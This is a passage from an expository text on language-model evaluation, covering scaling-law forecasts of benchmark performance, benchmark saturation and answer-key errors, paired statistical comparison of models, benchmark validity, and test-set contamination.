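Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model splits the text. In the earlier example, one model seemed to predict "the train was late" better than another only because it split the phrase into five tokens rather than four.

A common remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store text, since this length does not depend on the tokenizer:

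bits per byte = total negative log probability / (log 2 × number of bytes)

The phrase is 18 bytes long, and its total negative log probability is 4.605 for both models, so both get 4.605 / (0.693 × 18) = 0.37 bits per byte. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this unit to compare models with different tokenizers.

Models trained on different data have training losses on different texts, so comparing them requires a common validation text, and the choice of text can change the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. It tested them on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. At the same validation loss, the RedPajama models appeared to do better when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared to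 do better when it was computer code in 100 programming languages.

This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to predict code as well as a RedPajama model does, so at equal loss on code it is better at answering questions about English passages. Neither text is the correct one for measuring loss, so we can't use bits per byte to tell which training data is better for CoQA.

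### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this definition, extrapolating from the performance of smaller models is not enough alone to predict such an ability. The idea attracted attention partly because it suggested that further scaling might produce more unforeseen abilities.

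Schaeffer and two co-authors objected in 2023 that the sudden jumps could result from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-token answer exactly. If its chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% and then 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% and then 59%. A score that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes steady progress look like a jump.

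Du and colleagues tested this objection on their own models. On eight of their 12 tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, in English and in Chinese translation.

For the two exam benchmarks, the researchers replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Both metrics improved once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score had also improved somewhat before that, but this need not reflect any knowledge, because a model can lower its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On a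 question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75.

Both sides can be right, because the log probability of the correct answer can improve steadily for a long time before it overtakes those of the wrong answers. Du and colleagues show that switching to a continuous metric does not always remove the threshold. Whatever its cause, the threshold matters for forecasting, because we can't predict when improvement will begin from exam scores that are all at chance. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training data and tokenizer, so it can't be used as a general warning level.

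### Which tasks follow a scaling law?

Gadre and colleagues extended their predictions from loss to task performance. They fitted the average error rate over a group of tasks with the formula

error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants. They chose 17 of 46 tasks, those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by ten points. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted average error was off by 0.05% to 2.94% of its true value, depending on the training data.

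Predictions for individual tasks were much worse. The best was off by 2%, while the prediction for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a description, was off by 82% after training on one of the datasets. Even the accurate predictions of averages depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the smallest error in predicting an average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

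Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined each of the 46 tasks separately. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or suddenly improved after a flat stretch.

The same task could also behave differently in another study. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean scaling law in a second study. The two studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because the models' losses were too close together.

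*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, published by Apple in December 2025, came to a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) left out loss altogether and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. They held the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20 and fitted the law

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and C is compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four options, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

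If α is 0.2 and a model has an accuracy of 50%, the law gives the following values for other amounts of compute:

| Compute relative to that model | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6% | 18% | 33% | 50% | 65% | 76% |

Accuracy rises slowly at first, then faster, and slows again as it approaches 100%. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They fitted a scaling law for accuracy to the smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the worst case.

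A common method first predicts the log probability of the correct answer from compute, then predicts accuracy from that log probability. When the two were compared, its average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, about three times that of the direct law. The log probability tracked accuracy closely, but errors in the first prediction carried over into the second.

Different experimental conditions may explain part of the disagreement with Lourie, Hu and Cho. Krajewski and colleagues found reliable predictions only with a fixed mixture of training data and only above a minimum amount of compute that varies by task. When fitting the law, they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. The 46 tasks include many that small models could barely do, so some of the irregular results may come from models below this minimum. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, their law still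 fitted eight benchmarks, but performance on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

The two studies also define predictability differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss and classed a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, whereas the direct law is itself S-shaped. Once small models clearly beat chance, a developer with a fixed dataset and training method can therefore often forecast the benchmark score of a model trained with several times more compute. The law can't predict how much compute it will take for models to clearly beat chance on a new and difficult task.

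### Loss after reinforcement learning

All these results concern pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can substantially change performance on tasks without any change in pretraining compute. Two models with the same pretraining loss may therefore have very different abilities.

Measuring the loss on web text again afterwards does not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning no longer rewards a model for predicting what people write. Suppose people begin a certain kind of solution in two ways, each half the time. A pretrained model that gives each beginning a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at this point. If the first beginning leads to a correct answer more often, reinforcement learning may raise its probability to 0.95 and lower the other to 0.05. The average loss is then

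−(log 0.95 + log 0.05) / 2 = 1.52

The model has become better at solving the problem and worse at predicting how people start. Over a whole body of web text, such changes may be hard to detect among millions of tokens unrelated to solving problems.

Loss also does not depend on how a model is used. It is the same whether a user accepts the model's first answer or lets it make five attempts, although the chance of success can be very different.

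### Statistics from worked solutions

If web text contains too few of the tokens that matter, researchers can measure a model's predictions on text that contains more of them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) does this with worked solutions to benchmark problems. The model being tested reads a solution that someone else has written and predicts each next token, without having to solve the problem itself. This takes one pass per solution and can detect progress in a model that would still fail to solve the problem.

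The researchers calculate ten quantities at each token. They include the loss, whether the actual token is the model's first choice or among its top five, and how uncertain the model is. The researchers then average each quantity in eight ways that give more weight to different tokens, for example rare ones or those where the model is uncertain. For a quantity m and a weight w, the result is

(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_T m_T) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T)

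This gives 80 statistics for each model and benchmark. One is the model's rate of agreement with the solution, with more weight on rare tokens so that common words do not outweigh everything else, as they do in ordinary loss.

In the main test, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used solutions written by three open-weight models, including those with wrong answers, though they describe the solutions as expert. They trained a program on the models' scores on four benchmarks to combine the 80 statistics into a ranking, then tested that ranking on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 possible pairs of test benchmarks.

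The table shows the average rank correlation with the models' true scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the learned combination, which drew on benchmark scores that the loss did not use. In each round, the researchers trained the program on 60% of the models and tested it on all 18, so most of the models in the test had also been used to train it, though on other tasks. The loss may also have done worse than necessary, because it was averaged per token and the six model families do not all split text into tokens in the same way. With only 18 models, a correlation of 0.36 on a single benchmark could easily be due to chance. Still, the single statistic, which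 was chosen using the other benchmarks and involved no learned combination, also did better than the loss.

A second experiment addressed the choice of training data, where ordinary loss is least reliable. Patel and colleagues took 25 datasets and tried to predict which of any two would produce the better billion-parameter model. Using a single statistic and models with only 4 million parameters, they were right for more than 85% of the pairs. Ranking the datasets by small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, because very small models score close to chance. The benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, so the result may not hold for difficult reasoning.

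The researchers also predicted one model's later accuracy on ten benchmarks from the first eighteenth of its training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their statistics and 5.9 with loss. Their method gave the best prediction on five of the benchmarks and was less accurate than loss on three.

No single statistic worked best in all three experiments, and Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on open-ended writing or on agents. The method also requires solutions, which are difficult to get for problems that neither people nor models can yet solve. The researchers needed scores from existing benchmarks to choose and combine the statistics, so the method still depends on benchmarks that can distinguish good models from bad ones.

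## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

As models improve, benchmarks tend to stop distinguishing good models from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems: 98.2%, 98.2%, 98.3%, 99.0% and 99.2%. The highest and lowest of these scores are only five problems apart, so the order of the five models means little.

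Scores can bunch together like this for three reasons. The models may have mastered the task, leaving no difference to find. The answer key may contain mistakes, which cap the score below 100%. Or the models may still differ, but by less than a test of that size can detect. The right fix depends on the reason, since adding items won't help if the models have mastered the task, and a test with too few items needs more than a corrected key.

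### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the key is wrong for 50 of them, or 5%. A model gives a wrong answer to 3% of the items, whether or not the key is right. On the 950 items with a correct key, it makes 28.5 errors on average. On the other 50 it gives 48.5 correct answers and gets no credit for them. The benchmark therefore records 77 errors, and the share that are really faults in the key is

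48.5 / (28.5 + 48.5) = 63%

(This assumes that when the model and the key are both wrong, they agree. If they never agree, the share is 64%.)

In this example, mistakes in the answer key limit a perfect model to 95%, and a model that is right 97% of the time scores 92.3%. Halving that model's true error rate to 1.5% raises its score to 93.65%, a gain of 1.35 points instead of the 1.5 it would gain with a correct key. Mistakes in the key then account for 78% of its recorded errors. Scattered mistakes in the key therefore do little to narrow the gaps between models' scores, and mainly hide how close the models are to perfect.

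In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 benchmarks that researchers regarded as saturated. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K was faulty. In reading tests, up to 30% of questions were faulty, largely because they had more acceptable answers than the key listed. In one arithmetic problem, you have 14 bags of cookies and must find how many bags you have, but the listed answer is 2. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' recorded errors were faults in the benchmark. The true number of faults may be higher, since nobody inspected the questions on which every model's answer matched the key.

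MMLU is more than six years old, and researchers are still finding wrong answers in its answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They confirmed that 63 of those questions, or 1.2%, had wrong keys, so correcting them would raise a strong model's score by only about one percentage point.

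Wrong labels can also make a benchmark with low scores seem to have more room for improvement than it does. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition benchmark, and also accepted answers that two model judges considered correct. The best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%.

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check a model's code. *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three independent reviews of each, to select 500 sound ones. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16%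 of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. A model could still pass by guessing an unstated requirement or by having seen the solution in training. Exposure to solutions in training was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark for similar flaws. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published coding leaderboard should include the results of such an audit and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

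Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so researchers use models' results to find suspicious ones. Strong models should answer a sound question correctly more often than weak ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flag questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers falls outside the range expected if the scores reflected a single ability. When experts reviewed the flagged questions in nine benchmarks, up to 84% were faulty.

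*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a related method to the results of 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. The benchmarks' makers had copied some of the mistakes from older datasets without correcting them. The audit also covered reward models, which predict the response people would prefer. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. It had probably been trained on the test data or tuned to that benchmark.

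### Has the task been mastered?

Once researchers have corrected a benchmark's answer key, the remaining errors are the model's own. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the faulty questions in their benchmark samples and retested the models. On most of the benchmarks, no model got everything right. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Researchers had largely stopped using these benchmarks because they assumed the remaining errors were noise, so developers had little reason to look for such failures.

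Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may no longer fail in the same places. But a recent Google DeepMind test, Humanity's First Exam, measures the share of easy questions that models get right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a best result of 92.4%. This standard is much stricter than average accuracy. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Someone who uses a model for a simple job thousands of times a day may care about the last 1%, even if the benchmark can no longer rank the leading models.

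### The saturation index

One way to measure saturation is to set a score threshold. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when more than half of the tested models score above 80%. SNIPS, which tests whether a model can recognise the intent of a user's command, is saturated by this rule because 32 of 41 models scored above 80%. But a benchmark can meet this threshold and still tell models apart, since a large test could easily separate a model at 82% from one at 95%.

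Akhtar and colleagues instead compare the spread of the top scores with the uncertainty in them. If s₁ is the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of items, they calculate

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index, S, is 1 if the best and fifth-best models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the standard error. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, and very high when it is at least 0.9.

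The standard error here is the usual one for the difference between two independent scores, except that it divides by √n instead of n, so a test with 1,000 items is treated as if it had about 32. The researchers chose this because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to dominate.

Take a benchmark whose best score is 92% and fifth-best 89%. With 1,000 items, SE is 7.4 percentage points, R is 0.41 and S is 0.85, which counts as high saturation. With the full sample size, SE is 1.3 points, R is 2.3 and S is 0.005, which is in the lowest category. The same two scores give these results for other sizes of test:

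| Number of items | S with the reduced sample size | S with the full sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 (very high) | 0.59 (moderate) |
| 1,000 | 0.85 (high) | 0.005 (very low) |
| 10,000 | 0.59 (moderate) | almost 0 (very low) |

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. Most came from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and the researchers added others to cover more languages and formats. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high. A team of 23 researchers also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, who wrote the questions and whether the test items were public.

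Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Neither keeping the test items private nor asking for free text instead of multiple choice made a clear difference. Benchmarks in several languages looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones. The researchers conclude that saturation comes mostly from long exposure and limited measurement precision, and that common safeguards do not prevent it.

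### How far the conclusions hold

The count of 29 depends heavily on the reduced sample size. With the full sample size, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category, though their order changes little (the rank correlation is 0.92). For a test with 1,000 items, the reduction makes the standard error 5.6 times as large, so the test can count as highly saturated even when its best and fifth-best models are 3.4 ordinary standard errors apart. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is one of the paper's examples of high saturation, with an S of 0.77. But its top five scores span 3.9 points on 1,000 items, or 2.9 ordinary standard errors, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96.

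Using the full sample size would not fix the index, because the highest of five scores is always at least as high as the lowest. If five equally good models took separate tests, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 1.6 standard errors by chance alone. That gives an S of about 0.07, which would put the models in the index's second-lowest category.

The ordinary standard error may also be too small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied tests graded by model judges and included the variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. The corrected standard errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times the usual ones. But there is no reason to expect this factor to grow with the number of items in the way the reduced sample size implies.

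The finding that larger tests are less saturated comes partly from the formula for S, which includes the number of items. A larger test therefore gets a lower S for the same scores, as the table shows. More items do improve precision, but the correlation between test size and S is not independent evidence that they do.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. When only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The index measures only the first condition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an S of 0.99 with top scores around 79%. This could easily be stagnation, which a better model would end. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*,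 say a breakthrough can end stagnation and give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

A high index at a low score may also mean that the questions have no single right answer. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) calculated the index separately for four types of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar argues that no model can reach full marks in writing because quality depends partly on the reader, in ways a model cannot work out from the prompt. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if the leading models had similar weaknesses as writers.

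Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too small a sample to show whether keeping items private reduces saturation. Even if privacy cut the true rate of saturation from 50% to 20%, there would still be an 18% chance that at least two of the four were saturated, and privacy would seem to have no effect.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weak. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that included the other properties, though that regression fitted many factors to only 60 benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks may also hide some of the effect of age, because the researchers needed up-to-date scores and developers often stop reporting a benchmark once it is saturated.

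The advantage of expert-written benchmarks is also hard to separate from age, because the crowdsourced ones were older. The study still shows that the best models often score close together on many kinds of benchmarks, but it can't establish what causes this or which design would prevent it.

### Comparing models item by item

The saturation index treats two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. When models take the same test, Miller's method of subtracting the scores item by item is more precise. If both models get an item right, or both get it wrong, it contributes nothing to the gap between them. Only the items on which exactly one model is right matter. If d is the share of such items and g is the gap between the two scores, the standard error of the gap is

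SE = √((d − g²)/n)

Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 items. If their results on each item were unrelated, they would differ on about 31% of the items, and the 2-point gap would be 1.1 standard errors. If they differ on only 6%, or 60 items, the higher-scoring model must have answered 40 of those correctly and the other model 20. The standard error is then 0.77 points, and the gap is 2.6 standard errors. McNemar's test treats each of the 60 items as a coin toss, as it would be if the models were equally good. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen only about 1.4% of the time.

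Most pairs of models differ on more than 6% of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs on many benchmarks. For models with similar scores, the variance of the difference on a single item was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy this is 0.16, so the models differ on about 16% of items. A difference on only 6% of items is more likely between closely related models, such as two versions of the same model.

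| | Items on which the models differ | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Items needed for 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated results | 31% | 1.75 points | 1.1 | about 2,950 |
| Typical pair of models | 16% | 1.26 points | 1.6 | about 1,540 |
| Closely related models | 6% | 0.77 points | 2.6 | about 570 |

Comparing two models on the same questions also removes much of the effect of errors in the answer key. If both models correctly answer a mislabelled question, both lose the point and the gap between their scores stays the same. Ambiguous questions distort the comparison more, because the models may interpret them differently and so appear to differ in ability.

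Asking the model each question several times and averaging the scores can improve precision further. This reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the test. Miller calculates the effect for a test where the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

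Wang estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. Without either method, a gap between models that solve about half the problems must be around 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per problem and 3.5 after averaging over five successive saved versions of each model.

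Leaderboards seldom allow two models to be compared question by question because they publish only overall scores. Even with MMLU's 14,042 test questions, an analysis using the software library *evalci* found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were 0.8 points apart. Without results for each question, the analysis had to treat the scores as independent. It also had to allow for the 36 pairs among the nine models compared, since about two pairs would pass the usual threshold by chance if all nine models were equal. By Wang's rule, the same gap would be about 3.1 standard errors in a paired comparison, which would probably be significant.

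Tests of long tasks have the opposite problem. They often have fewer than 1,000 items, and Wang mentions that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. A model may work for hours on one item and produce a single pass or fail. Some researchers accept such small tests because models can't pass a hard task by guessing. Wang agrees that a single success is enough if the task is a famous open problem. But once models succeed on some tasks and fail on others, chance affects the score much as it does on a multiple-choice test.

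### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Developers who compare small models during training also need to know which benchmarks are reliable. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this by dividing a benchmark's signal by its noise. The signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's average score. The noise is how much one model's score varies across its last few saved versions (the standard deviation), divided by that model's average score.

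Suppose 25 small models average 36% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, their scores range from 30% to 42%, but a single model's score fluctuates by 1.5 points near the end of training, so the range is 8 times the fluctuation. On the second, their scores range only from 34% to 38%, but the fluctuation is 0.2 points, so the range is 20 times the fluctuation. The second benchmark is more useful for choosing between the models, although their scores on it are closer together.

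The researchers tested the idea by training small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, on 25 different datasets. They checked how often a benchmark ranked two of these models in the same order as billion-parameter models trained on the same two datasets. The benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicted this agreement well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. Noise also affected scaling laws, which were used to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models. These predictions tended to be less accurate on benchmarks where the larger model's score fluctuated more.

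A larger test did not always have a better ratio. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios, the small models' rankings agreed with the larger models' rankings 2.6 percentage points more often than they did on the full test. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be there by chance, so the evidence is weak.

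Changing the scoring rule made a bigger difference. The researchers measured the model's loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of checking the answer it gave. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, this raised the ratio from 1.9 to about 88, and agreement between the small models' rankings and the larger ones' rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. The small models could solve almost none of these problems, but their losses still differed. The change improved agreement on 90% of the benchmarks. Averaging the scores of each model's last few saved versions helped less, raising agreement on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

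These ratios depend on the models used to calculate them. A benchmark that separates 25 small models well may be saturated for the leading ones, so developers have to recalculate the ratio as models improve. The signal also depends only on the best and worst models in the group, so one very weak model can make it large even if all the others have the same score. A high ratio does not mean that a benchmark measures anything useful, since a test that gave more points for longer answers could also separate models reliably.

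## Does a benchmark score measure the ability it is named after?

A benchmark can reliably distinguish between models without measuring the ability it is named after. Suppose a test called "reasoning" consists of mathematics problems whose solutions are on the web. A model can pass by working out the answers or by reproducing solutions from its training text, and it would get the same score either way.

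Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately created an extreme case of test contamination. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, far too small for competition mathematics, on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set. With about 100 copies, the models' scores rose to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, about as many as models that had never seen the test.

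Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly. Validity depends on which model is tested and what people conclude from the score. A MATH score had no validity as a measure of reasoning for the models that had memorised the benchmark, but it may be quite valid for a model that has never seen the problems.

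### From an ability to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps from an ability to a claim about a model. In GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The benchmark's makers defined it through grade-school problems that need only basic arithmetic, wrote word problems of that kind, counted an answer as correct if the final number matched the key, and drew conclusions about how well a model reasons.

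Each step can go wrong separately. If the definition of an ability is vague, two benchmarks can share a name but test different things. One test of "harmlessness" might check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while another might check whether it avoids insults.

Even when an ability is clearly defined, a benchmark's tasks may not be representative of it. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do calculations with large numbers, which are harder for models.

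The scoring can be faulty too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for running benchmarks scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%, because of a programming error that they helped to fix.

Finally, a claim based on a benchmark score can be broader than what the benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but someone who cites it as evidence of logical reasoning in general needs to show how the two are related.

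### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how often benchmark makers attend to these steps, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not test language models' abilities. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

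| What the benchmark papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they measure | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Take at least some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Use exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Items were often chosen for convenience. 12.3% of the benchmarks used only datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% partly relied on them.

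The percentages are rough. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is complete agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review records only what the papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

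Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K as an example:

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, but the test does not separate reading comprehension from reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips also cost points; the scoring program could do the final calculation |
| Choose representative tasks | The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions |
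| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, because the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of questions, and no marker text to help developers filter out the test |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, with repeated runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the test's validity | Compares the questions with earlier datasets, but does not link them to reasoning in general |

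A year earlier, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. The criteria include aspects of a benchmark's design, such as whether it gives the score expected from guessing, and of its upkeep, such as whether someone is available to answer questions. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise.

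The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers the code and data that others need to run the test. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce their published results. MMLU was rated lowest, with 5.5 points, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. Developers regularly reported models' scores on both without mentioning the difference between the benchmarks' ratings.

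These grades reflect how carefully a benchmark was built and documented more than whether it is valid. Every criterion has the same weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability. Reuel and colleagues leave construct validity to experts in each subject. A model can still score well on a carefully documented test through recall, and MMLU's low grade does not show that its questions are a poor measure of knowledge.

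### Detecting contamination

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, explains a typical method. A program looks in every training document for a run of eight tokens that also appears in a test question. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores how much of the question, the answer and any accompanying passage the document contains. The models' developers removed documents that scored 0.85 or more. They acknowledge that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

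Filtering benchmark questions out of training data may miss many equivalent problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 260 gigabytes of the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, for text similar in meaning to benchmark questions. A language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same problem. All the questions in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. None of the published filtering methods removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

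Some of this overlap is hard to call contamination. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for beginning programmers. But the search also found that data used for Olmo's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported results on that benchmark and have since corrected the error.

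Outsiders rarely have access to the training data. They can check whether a model gives test questions unusually high probabilities, but this works poorly for text that appeared in training only once or twice. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests in which such methods did little better than chance. A detector that examined a model's internal activity scored 54.0 after one exposure and 51.9 after two, where guessing scores 50.

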